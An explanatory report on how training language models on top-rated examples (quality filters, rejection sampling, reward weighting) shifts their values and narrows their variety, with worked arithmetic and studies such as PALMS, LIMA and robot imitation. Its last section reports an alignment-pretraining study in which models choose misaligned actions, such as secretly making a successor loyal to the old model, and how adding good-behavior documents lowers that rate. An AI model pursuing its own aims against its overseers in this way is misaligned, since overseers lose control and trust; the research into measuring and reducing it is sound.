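# What training on only the best-rated human behavior does to a model's values

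## Where AI training keeps only the best-rated human behavior

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous number of examples, most of them written by people. Developers usually score these examples, or have another program score them, and train mainly on the ones that score well. The best-rated slice is the part of a body of human or machine behavior that developers keep after scoring. Developers filter examples this way mostly to make models more capable, but the filtering may also affect which positions a model takes on moral and political questions, and how many different positions it takes.

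### The stages of training

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released all the data and intermediate versions behind the open models in *Olmo 3*, so their work is a convenient example. Training starts with pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way, about three quarters of them from web pages. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has had little practice at answering requests. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and two shorter follow-up phases took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

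Post-training makes up the rest of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates chosen example answers, called demonstrations. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. The model can learn from the pairs directly, or developers can first use them to train a reward model, which predicts the score raters would give an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a checker scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The Chinese developer DeepSeek still treats supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the standard recipe in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), with a last step in which the model learns from a teacher model. DeepSeek made no substantial changes to those algorithms and credits essentially all of the model's gains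 to better training data and practice environments.

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning both use bad answers as examples to move away from. The four practices below mostly drop the low-scoring material or give it less weight instead, and the model imitates what is left.

### Quality filtering of web text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) reduced 240 trillion tokens of it to DCLM-Baseline, a widely used training set of 3.8 trillion tokens. They first used simple rules to filter out spam, repetition and other problems, and then removed duplicates. Next, they scored the quality of every remaining page with a small classifier, trained on about 400,000 documents to tell good examples from ordinary web text, and kept the top 10 percent.

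The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where users vote on simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), this reference set is mostly instruction and question-and-answer writing, with little that resembles an encyclopedia or a book. A page therefore scores well if it looks like a helpful reply.

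*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1 percent of Common Crawl. The token counts above work out to 1.6 percent, and when Mohri and colleagues ran the same filters on a random sample, 2.1 percent survived. Most of the text in that sample was removed before any classifier had judged its quality: the English-language filter alone left 28.2 percent, and the full set of cleaning rules left 13 percent. A discarded page may be badly written, but it may also be a duplicate or not in English. The losses were similar for Olmo 3, which started with 252.6 billion web documents. Cleaning left 38.8 billion, removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and the final mix contained 3.15 billion, or about 1.2 percent of the original number.

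People decide what the classifier should look for when they pick the reference set, and different developers have picked differently. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI used a curated web collection, Wikipedia and books for GPT-3, and deliberately let some low-scoring pages through. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports removing mass-produced and templated pages and, among long documents, prioritizing scientific papers and technical reports. The choice of filter affects which sites rank highest. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the DCLM-style filter with one that scores educational level, on the same snapshot of the web. Only 368 of the thousand web domains that each favored most were on both lists. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) conclude that such classifiers measure something close to similarity of style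 or subject.

### Demonstrations written or chosen to a standard

For early chat models, paid contractors wrote many of the demonstrations, following written guidelines. Today another model often writes them, and a program decides which to keep. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues gathered prompts from public collections and had two other developers' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, write many of the answers. For one large set of programming questions, they generated up to 16 answers to each question and kept those that passed automated tests written by yet another model. They also removed answers with unfinished reasoning or excessive repetition, along with any whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Most of these rules concern the quality of the work, but the one about political values selects directly for values.

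*Marathoner* (2026), a project on very long autonomous tasks, used a simpler rule. A model called Kimi K3 attempted the tasks, and an attempt became a demonstration only if the finished work passed every test, which left 40,820 demonstrations. It is hard to estimate what percentage this kind of selection discards in general, because much of the selection happens before anyone writes an answer, when the developer decides whose answers the model will imitate.

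### Best-of-n and rejection sampling fine-tuning

A developer can also select from the model's own output. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model itself. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the developer also collects the winning answers and trains the model to imitate them. With n at 4, the developer discards at least three quarters of the answers.

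The rule for selecting the best answers affects which prompts remain in the training data. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. One rule keeps the best answer to each prompt. Another pools all twenty answers and keeps the five with the highest scores, which in this example selects two answers to one prompt and none to another. On a real dataset, the pooled rule could leave out whole subjects on which the reward model scores every answer low.

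Meta used the per-prompt version for *Llama 2* (2023). It sampled answers from its largest chat model, kept the one its reward model scored highest for each prompt, and trained both that model and the smaller ones on the selected answers. Since then, developers have often selected answers by checking whether they are correct. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples by rejection sampling, using a language model to judge some of the answers against known solutions, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other work. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which covers a model for physical-world tasks, describes sampling four attempts per question and keeping about a million examples.

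The share of attempts that survives filtering depends on how good the model already is. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which concerns weather reporting, 31.7 percent of a small model's attempts earned full credit and met the basic conditions, against 55.0 percent for a model almost seven times its size. The developers then kept at most two successes per question, preferring those with fewer errors along the way, then fewer turns, then shorter length. These preferences are sensible, but they also mean that among equally correct answers, the model mostly imitates those that are shorter and take fewer turns.

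### Weighting examples by reward

The last method, reward-weighted regression, trains the model on every example instead of applying a cutoff. Each example counts in proportion to its reward or some function of it, so better examples have more influence. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compares this method with rejection sampling for a model that produces text and pictures. An automatic scorer rated 357,300 samples. Rejection sampling kept the 57.1 percent that cleared a threshold and weighted them equally. The best version of reward weighting beat it on every benchmark reported.

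Developers can also favor higher-rated pretraining text by repeating it. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality and repeated the better levels more often. In one curve they show, the worst 40 percent of pages are dropped and the model trains on the top 5 percent seven times. A summary like "about 1.2 percent of documents kept" therefore understates how concentrated the training is, because some of the kept pages are repeated more than others.

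### Three things "best" can mean

The "best" answer can mean the most skillful one, the one people like most, or the one a good person would give. Ratings in AI training don't separate these meanings, though an answer can easily be best in one sense and not the others. For example, a fraudulent letter can be skillfully written, and a flattering reply can be popular. Someone who clumsily tells a friend an unwelcome truth may be doing the right thing, but would score poorly on both skill and popularity.

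Most of the raters above measure skill or popularity. Unit tests and answer checks measure skill. Reddit votes measure what one forum's readers liked, and a reward model trained on people's comparisons measures what those people liked, which can include correctness, manners, length and tone in unknown proportions. The final test of a quality filter is usually practical. Li and colleagues judged their filters by how well models trained on the filtered data did on benchmarks, and found human judgments of quality of limited use in choosing data.

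Developers make moral judgments at fewer points. They block adult websites, and they add prompts about dangerous or abusive requests to teach the model how to respond. In the fine-tuning data for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts, or 4 percent, are safety prompts of this kind. So if selection improves a model's values, it does so mostly because skillful or popular writing also tends to express good values, and whether such writing does is an empirical question.

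### Measuring values and variety

Studying that requires a working definition of a model's values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) treats them as hidden positions behind a model's answers to questions that call for judgment, and estimates them from the stances those answers openly take. For example, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a stance, which can be support, neutral or oppose, while "What is the current immigration rate?" calls for a fact. A model's value on a topic is then the probability of each of the three stances, averaged over many questions and answers.

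Bhatia and colleagues chose 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. The model answers each question five times, in at most 256 tokens. A second model, GPT-4o, estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic, and the researchers average the estimates. Two of them checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent.

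This gives a usable number, but a neutral answer gets the same score whether it comes from weighing both sides or from a habit of declining to answer. Bhatia and colleagues classed 72.3 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat, a popular fine-tuning set, as neutral. They suspect that much of the neutrality in models trained on it comes from refusals by the older chatbot that wrote its answers. Because the scores are averages, a model that scores half support and half oppose on immigration might answer every question at random, or it might have firm but different views on border controls and on asylum. A stance in a short answer is also weak evidence of the reasons behind it, or of what the model would do when it has tools and a task to finish.

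Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in wording, meaning or stance. Differences in wording are the easiest to count and the least informative. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, warns that the n answers in best-of-n often use different words to say nearly the same thing. A model's wording could still vary widely after the model had lost most of its variety of opinion.

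### Three possible effects and four views of them

Training on only the best-rated behavior could shift a model's values, reduce the variety in its answers, or both. For example, a model asked a hundred times whether a town should ban cars from its center might give 50 answers in favor, 30 against and 20 neutral. If training changed the split to 30 in favor, 50 against and 20 neutral, the model's values would have shifted with no loss of variety in stance. If the split stayed the same but every answer in favor now gave the same reason in the same words, the model would have lost variety without a shift in values. If all hundred answers were in favor, both would have happened.

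The third possible effect is that the model's stance shifts for reasons unrelated to the issue. Suppose the raters liked confident writing, and the answers in favor of banning cars happened to sound more confident. Selecting the best-rated answers would then move the model toward banning cars, though no rater had expressed a view on cars. Training would build the raters' bias into the model, and nobody could tell from the stances alone whether the shift was a considered change of position.

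People hold roughly four views about these effects. The first is that good examples teach good values, because a model that imitates careful, decent people picks up the outlook behind what they write. The second is that imitating the top fraction of human behavior limits harm, because a model that stays within what capable people do is less likely to do something extreme than one that searches for the highest possible score. A third, more critical view is that selection mainly passes on the raters' tastes and presents the preferences of a few people or programs as quality in general. The fourth is that models should also learn from bad examples labeled as bad, since a model that has never seen bad behavior may be poor at recognizing or avoiding it.

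## How selecting the top fraction changes what a model learns

Top-q selection, best-of-n and reward-weighted regression look like different procedures, but they all change how common each kind of example is, and the model then imitates the new mix. Write p(x) for the original probability of a piece of behavior x, such as one possible reply to a message. Selection gives x a weight w(x) that depends on its rating, and the new probability is:

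new p(x) = p(x) × w(x) ÷ average weight

Dividing by the average weight makes the new probabilities add up to one. The model then learns to make the weighted examples as probable as possible. The best possible fit is exactly the reweighted distribution p(x), as Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, so a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would learn it. The methods differ only in the weight they give each example.

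| Method | Weight on x | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-q selection | 1 if x is in the best-rated fraction q, otherwise 0 | With q = 0.1, every kept example becomes 10 times as common |
| Best-of-n | n × u^(n−1), where u is the share of answers rated below x | With n = 10, the very best answer becomes 10 times as common, and a median one about 50 times rarer |
| Reward-weighted regression | The reward r(x) | An example with twice the average reward becomes twice as common |
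| Exponential weighting | exp(r(x)/β), where β sets the strength | Each extra β of reward multiplies the weight by 2.72 |

The best-of-n weight comes from the n chances x has to be drawn and the requirement that the other n − 1 answers all score lower.

Exponential weighting is also relevant to developers who don't weight their training examples. Many kinds of preference optimization and reinforcement learning aim to maximize reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note that the exact solution to this problem is the starting distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. The ideal end point of these methods therefore belongs to the same family as top-q selection.

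All four methods multiply the original probabilities, so none of them can produce behavior that had zero probability to begin with. Top-q selection also can't make any kind of behavior more than 1/q times as common as it was, and the quantilizer's safety argument relies on this limit.

### Reward-weighted regression and where it ends up

*Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) gives conditions under which each update of an early method of this type, Hinton's relative payoff procedure, is guaranteed to raise the average reward, even when it changes the model's parameters a lot. The proof treats the update as a form of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between weighting the data and refitting a model to them. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal,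 2007) applies the idea to training robot arms. The arm tries movements with some random variation, and the program fits a new controller to these movements, giving the more successful ones more weight. A simulated arm with three joints learned motor commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones in about two hours of practice.

For a task with many steps, the update multiplies the probability of each action by the total reward expected after taking it, then divides by the average of that expected reward over all actions the model might have taken. For a single reply, the new probability is the old one times the reply's reward, r(x), divided by the average reward.

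Suppose a model gives two replies equally often, one with a reward of 3 and the other with a reward of 1. The average reward is 2, so one update raises the better reply's probability to 3/2 × 50 percent, or 75 percent. If the updated model then generates new replies and the developer repeats the update, the probability rises to 90 percent, and after a third round to 96 percent. The average reward goes from 2 to 2.5 to 2.8 over the first two updates. Each gain equals the variance of the reward divided by its average, so improvement stops only when all the replies the model still gives have the same reward.

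Štrupl and colleagues prove that this process converges to a global optimum, where the model chooses only the highest-reward actions. They assume that rewards are positive and bounded, that the sets of situations and actions are compact (roughly, closed and limited in extent), and that the starting model gives every action some probability. They also assume that the model can match any target distribution exactly and that the program knows the true expected rewards. A language model's neural network can only approximate the target distribution. In such cases, they write, the best one can expect is a local optimum, a solution that no small change would improve.

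The optimum is also only as good as the reward. If the score measures polish, the process converges on the most polished replies, whatever their content. The theorem covers repeated rounds of training on the model's own outputs, while a single pass over a fixed collection of human writing is only one step.

That step can be very small, depending on where the reward scale starts. If the two replies above had been worth 103 and 101 points, the better one would have risen only from 50 to 50.5 percent, because the same two-point gap is tiny compared with the average. Developers often avoid this by using an exponential function of the reward, as Peters and Schaal did. But Štrupl and colleagues show that transforming the reward can change which solution is best, contrary to Peters and Schaal's argument that a suitable transformation would not. This can happen when outcomes depend partly on luck.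 For example, an action that always earns 3 points is better on average than one that earns 0 or 5 with equal chances, but exponential weighting favors the gamble because exp(5) is more than twice exp(3).

### How far each method moves the distribution

KL divergence measures the size of the whole change. It is the average of log(new p(x) / old p(x)) over behavior drawn from the new distribution. Top-q selection makes every kept example 1/q times as common, so the divergence is log(1/q), or 2.30 nats when q is 0.1. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.40 nats when n is 10. Best-of-ten moves the distribution less because there is a 35 percent chance that none of the ten draws lands in the top tenth, in which case the winner comes from outside it.

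Beirami and colleagues prove that the best-of-n formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that it can be far off when the model is likely to give the same answer more than once. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the rater prefers yes, selection can at most make every answer yes. This would move the model by log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula works well for longer answers. If no single answer has a probability above 1 in 10,000, their result limits the error to 0.018 nats for n = 10.

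Developers use a small KL divergence as a sign that a model has kept its earlier abilities, but it is a poor sign that the model has kept its variety. Deleting every reply of a kind that used to make up 1 percent of replies raises the divergence by only 0.01 nats, even if no other kind expressed some minority view. The loss is easier to see in a divergence averaged over the original behavior instead of the new behavior. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n for best-of-n measured this way, which is 6.70 nats for n = 10. For top-q selection this divergence is infinite, because some of the original behavior now has zero probability.

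### An example: replies to a friend who asks for a lie

These numbers don't show which traits have changed. Suppose a developer has collected 100 replies that people wrote to friends who asked them to lie on their behalf. Fifty are frank and polite, 30 are frank and blunt, and 20 agree to lie. Raters score the replies only for polish. Each frank and polite reply has a 16 percent chance of reaching the top tenth. The blunt replies and those that agree to lie are equally unpolished on average, so each has a 4 percent chance.

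| Reply | Before selection | Chance of being kept | Expected number kept | Share after selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank and polite | 50 | 16% | 8 | 80% |
| Frank and blunt | 30 | 4% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Agrees to lie | 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 8% |

The share of frank replies has risen from 80 to 92 percent, though no rater cared about frankness. A model trained on the kept replies would be more honest in this situation, but the improvement depends entirely on which replies happened to be polished. The ratio of blunt refusals to lies is still three to two, because among unpolished replies the raters had no preference between them.

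If the replies that agreed to lie had been smoother, the same raters would have had the opposite effect. For example, if each of those 20 replies had had a 16 percent chance of being kept, and each of the 80 frank ones an 8.5 percent chance, the share of frank replies would have fallen from 80 to 68 percent.

The example also shows that little of the total change may involve values. Keeping the top tenth moves the distribution by 2.30 nats. The shift in frankness accounts for about 0.06 nats, and the shift among the three kinds of reply for about 0.19. The rest comes from more polished replies replacing less polished ones within each kind.

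Weighting replies by score would have had a smaller side effect than keeping only the best ones. Suppose the developer had kept all 100 replies and weighted each by a score out of ten, with the frank and polite replies averaging 8 and the others 5. Frankness would then have risen to only 85 percent.

### Traits that the raters didn't score

The same reasoning works for traits that vary by degree, such as warmth or caution. If the rating and the trait are jointly normal (so each follows a bell curve) with correlation ρ, then each example's trait is ρ times its rating plus independent noise, with the trait and rating measured in standard deviations from their averages. Selecting examples by rating doesn't change the distribution of this noise.

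Among the top tenth, the average rating is 1.755 standard deviations above the old average, and the variance of the ratings is only 17 percent of what it was. The trait inherits a part of both changes:

shift in the trait's average = 1.755 × ρ standard deviations

new variance of the trait = old variance × (1 − 0.83 × ρ²)

| Correlation with the rating | Shift in average (standard deviations) | Variance left | Share of examples above the old average |
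| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 99% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 93% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 79% | 84% |
| 1 | 1.755 | 17% | 100% |

One pass of selection barely moves or narrows a trait that is unrelated to the rating. The shift in a trait's average depends on its correlation with the rating, and the loss of variance depends on the square of that correlation, so a weakly related trait can move noticeably while keeping nearly all its variety. At a correlation of 0.3, the average moves by half a standard deviation and only 7 percent of the variance disappears. Under these assumptions, if a model has lost much of its variety in some trait after one pass, the raters must have been scoring something very close to that trait.

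Selecting on a rating can also shift only a limited number of uncorrelated traits strongly, because their squared correlations with the rating can't add up to more than one. If a rating depended equally on a hundred such traits, its correlation with each would be at most 0.1, and keeping the top tenth would shift each by at most 0.18 standard deviations. Keeping the top 1 percent instead of the top 10 percent raises the multiplier on each correlation only from 1.755 to 2.67, while doubling the KL divergence to 4.61 nats.

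The bell-curve assumption doesn't cover one important case. Raters may dislike strong opinions on either side of an issue, so that stance and rating are related even though their correlation is zero. Suppose 30 replies support a policy, 40 are neutral and 30 oppose it, and that neutral replies have a 16 percent chance of being kept while the others have a 6 percent chance. After selection, 64 percent of the replies are neutral and 18 percent are on each side. The average stance is the same, but there is much less disagreement. To find out how selection affects opinions, researchers need to look at how ratings vary across the full range of stances, as well as at the correlation.

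All of this also assumes that the model copies its data exactly. A real network generalizes from its examples, so it may also change on traits that selection did not affect in the data, and only experiments can show how much.

### Hard cutoffs and soft weights

A developer who has decided what to reward still has to choose whether to drop the weaker examples or give them less weight. Much of the direct evidence comes from programs trained on recorded games and robot runs, where top-q selection is called percentile behavior cloning. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Light, Liu and Hu, 2024) defines it as ordinary imitation that gives full weight to examples from episodes whose total reward exceeds a threshold and ignores the rest.

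A stricter cutoff reduces bias, the systematic difference between the training data and the behavior the developer wants. But it leaves fewer examples, which increases variance, the degree to which the result depends on which examples were in the data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) derives a bound on the error in the training signal, with one term for bias, one for variance, and one that grows when there are few examples at the reward levels that count most.

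The variance term depends on how uneven the weights are. This unevenness can be expressed as an effective number of examples, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give a similarly stable result. The table below compares three kinds of weight on 1,000 recorded examples whose ratings follow a bell curve. The exponential weights are set to raise the average rating as much as keeping the top tenth does.

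| Method | Rise in average rating (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | Effective number of examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top tenth | 1.755 | 2.30 | 100 |
| Best-of-ten weights | 1.54 | 1.40 | 190 |
| Exponential weights | 1.755 | 1.54 | about 46 |

Exponential weighting raises the average rating as much as the hard cutoff does while changing the model's behavior less overall. This is expected, because it exactly solves the problem of maximizing ratings with a penalty for change. But it depends heavily on a few top-rated examples, so its results are less stable. Soft weighting reduces variance only if the largest weights are limited.

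Nguyen and colleagues tested a soft weighting that combines an exponential weight with a factor that keeps the mix closer to the recorded one. They used nine sets of recordings from simulated walking, hopping and running robots, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Their model also received a target score. It averaged 64.6 with no selection, 61.7 with soft weighting, and 56.5 when trained on only the top 10 percent of runs. They then added a rule that kept the model close to recorded actions when the target was very high. The averages rose to 73.1 with no selection, 76.5 with soft weighting and 71.8 with the hard cutoff. In both tests, the cutoff scored about five points below soft weighting and also below no selection.

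This comparison probably makes hard filtering look worse than it is. A model that receives a target score can distinguish good runs from bad ones, so removing the bad ones helps it less. Plain imitation of the top 10 percent, without any target, averaged 74.0, close to the full method's 76.5. The gap was largest on the recordings with the most poor runs, where plain imitation scored 59.7 and the full method scored 67.0. On the recordings that included expert runs, plain imitation scored slightly higher, at 104.3 against 102.9.

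Light and colleagues tried cutoffs of 10, 25 and 40 percent on three video games. Training on the top 10 percent gave average scores of 0.90, 1.73 and 1.79, compared with 1.00, 1.85 and 2.32 for training on everything. These differences mean little because scores varied so widely between runs, and all the averages were far below the 8.79 to 28.88 scored by the trained expert that produced the recordings. A single expert produced all the data for each game, so there was also less bad play to remove than in most collections of human behavior.

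### Robots that learn from people's demonstrations

Recent robot experiments are closer to this report's subject because people supply the behavior. *WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people remotely operating a two-armed robot to fold crumpled T-shirts. All the demonstrations succeeded, but many included pauses, dropped shirts and second attempts. The researchers trained a scoring model to judge from video how fast the task was progressing at each moment. They then kept only the one-second pieces that were faster than the average pace of a set of quick demonstrations, and gave faster pieces more weight.

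A robot trained by plain imitation on 4,124 demonstrations, each up to 90 seconds long, folded the shirt in 2 of 20 trials. A robot trained with selection and weighting, which kept 34.4 percent of the pieces of the demonstrations, succeeded in 19 of 20. When trained on only the quickest demonstrations, of up to 60 seconds, both robots succeeded every time, but the one trained with selection folded 56 shirts an hour instead of 32. Selection therefore improved the success rate more when the human behavior was more uneven.

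In these tests, most of the improvement came from the cutoff. Keeping the same 34.4 percent of pieces but weighting them equally gave 16 successes out of 20, and with so few trials the difference from 19 could be chance. Lowering the cutoff to keep 97 percent of the pieces gave only 3 successes. Nguyen and colleagues found a different pattern, and the size of the pieces may help explain why. Yu and colleagues discarded single seconds of hesitation, while a cutoff on whole runs also discards the good parts of a slow run.

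Training on less data could have helped by itself, so a fair test needs a control trained on a random selection of the same size. Lambert recommends the same check for language models, because a reward model isn't providing useful information if the answers it chooses don't beat randomly chosen ones. Yu and colleagues ran this control in a simulated task of putting bottles in a bin, with 512 test scenes. The robot placed 237 bottles per hour when trained on all the data, 230 when trained on a random 31.5 percent, and 290 when trained on the best-scored 31.5 percent.

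*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) used soft weights alone. The researchers showed a general video-and-language model the recording up to a given moment and measured the probability it gave that the robot had completed the task. Moments when this probability rose got more weight in training, up to 2, and moments when it fell got less, but never zero. With 50 human demonstrations for each of six tasks, such as putting a pen into a cup, the robot trained this way did better on every task than one trained by plain imitation. Counting partly completed tasks as fractions, it scored 40.7 out of 60 across all the trials, against 28.7 for plain imitation. Each task had only ten trials, and the study didn't compare soft weights with a hard cutoff.

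These results support the basic arithmetic on real human behavior. When a score tracks progress, training a robot on the better-scored parts helps it make more progress. In the correlation formula, the rated trait and the tested trait were nearly the same. Neither team measured a trait that the score ignored, such as how gently the robot handled the objects, so the experiments don't show how much selection changes unrated traits.

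## The view that good examples teach good values

In the robot experiments, imitating the better parts of human behavior made the robots better at the task. Some researchers expect character to work the same way. They think a model becomes what it imitates, so developers should show it people at their best. To predict what a patient teacher or an honest friend will write next, a model has to capture something about patience or honesty. Examples can also teach things that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as how to break bad news kindly, which most people can recognize but few could define precisely.

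Supporters also expect that teaching a model some good traits will give it others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, hoped that once a model had a detailed picture of a character, training it on a few of the character's traits would bring out the rest. This would help because no set of examples can cover every situation.

Many supporters want to start with the pretraining data. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, an essay about AI systems at least as capable as people, argues that later training can make bad behavior rare but can't remove it, so a cleverly worded prompt can bring it back. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, an untested proposal, would have a language model check every pretraining document against the developer's chosen principles, then drop the worst documents and rewrite the doubtful ones, so that the new model never learns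 the bad behavior.

### Eighty questions and answers

Solaiman and Dennison reported an early test of this idea in a 2021 OpenAI paper, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose eight sensitive subjects and wrote down the position they wanted GPT-3 to take on each. On human characteristics, for example, the model should treat beauty and likeability as subjective. On politics, it should be nonpartisan unless human rights or the law were at stake.

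They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy questions covered broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten covered subjects the model had handled badly, and the writer answered these from an outline of the desired answer. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) gives the size of the whole set as about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth of GPT-3's training data.

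Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on these answers. To check whether any well-written text would have the same effect, they also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. Every model then answered each of 40 new questions three times. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it.

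The largest model improved on all eight subjects:

| Subject | Average rating before | Average rating after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behavior | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

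The ratings improved more in larger models. The control models' automatic toxicity scores fell between those of the original models and those of the models trained on the 80 answers, so good writing alone helped a little. The fine-tuned model also seemed to have learned more than the 80 answers themselves, because 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match among them. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that it drew on similar text from its pretraining.

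The comparison with the control models probably overstates how much the choice of values contributed. OpenAI describes the control texts as similar in size and writing style, but they were excerpts, while the 80 good examples and the test were in question-and-answer form, so some of the difference may come from learning to answer a question at all. The original model, for example, described a healthy, wealthy old man with grandchildren when asked who the most beautiful person is. A better control would be equally well-written answers that take the opposite positions, which Solaiman and Dennison suggest as a further test.

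The quality of the writing seems to have affected the values too. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself. The resulting model wrote less well and tended to give more biased answers, although the researchers didn't investigate why. Even the final model made serious mistakes. When a pupil described sexual abuse by a teacher, it recognized the abuse and suggested telling the police, but said the pupil should be "very grateful" to have a choice.

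### Whether fine-tuning teaches more than style

*LIMA* (2023) offers an explanation for why a small number of examples can have a large effect. The project fine-tuned a model on 1,000 varied prompts with answers that all had the style of a helpful assistant. Some of these examples came from question-and-answer forums, and others were written by hand. The paper's explanation, which it calls the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

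This would fit OpenAI's results. A model that has already read millions of thoughtful answers may need only a few dozen more to learn that it should answer that way, and a larger model has more to draw on. But fine-tuning would then select from values the model has already picked up and add few new ones. In the worst case, the model learns to sound thoughtful without becoming better at moral judgment.

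*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) shows how this can happen in mathematics. The researchers trained one model on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school math problems. The LIMA model got many test problems wrong, yet it had the higher win rate when GPT-4o judged the answers. If a judge can be misled about arithmetic, where there is a correct answer to check, it could be misled at least as easily about values.

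Fine-tuning must teach more than style in the narrow sense, since Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning data largely set a model's stances. Still, if fine-tuning relies heavily on what the model already knows, the examples in its pretraining data should have a large effect on its values.

### Changing what models read about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to test the hypothesis that a model told to act as an AI assistant will behave the way its training text has led it to expect AI systems to behave. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that lie or seize power, so a model might learn to expect this of itself.

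To measure the effect, the researchers used 4,174 invented situations, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that the AI pursued its own aims against the wishes of the people in charge. In one example, a model designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the old model's own. The researchers based 2,671 of the situations on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

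Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the DCLM web collection. For some models, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other non-human intelligences. The filter flagged 9.30 percent of the main pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the data for a shorter second phase. They repeated other documents to keep the total amount of training the same.

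For other models, they added documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1 percent of the training text. Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and stories. Each described an AI that faced a situation like the one in an article-based question, chose the better action and explained why it rejected the other. None were based on the textbook questions, so those questions tested whether the training carried over to new situations.

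The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

| Training text | Article-based questions | Textbook-based questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Filtered, with good examples added | 4.2% | 4.0% |

Adding good examples lowered the rate on the article-based questions by 35.5 percentage points, compared with 13.8 for removing text, though it changed far less of the training data. Adding them only in a short final phase, about 1 percent of the base model's training, brought the unfiltered model's rate down to 0.9 percent. Developers could therefore try the method on a base model they already have. It lowered average scores on seven standard ability tests by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

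Much of the effect survived fine-tuning and preference optimization. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for the model trained with good examples. But there are other ways to get such a low rate, since Olmo 2, an ordinary open model of about the same size that was not trained on these documents, chose the misaligned action 7.7 percent of the time on the same test.

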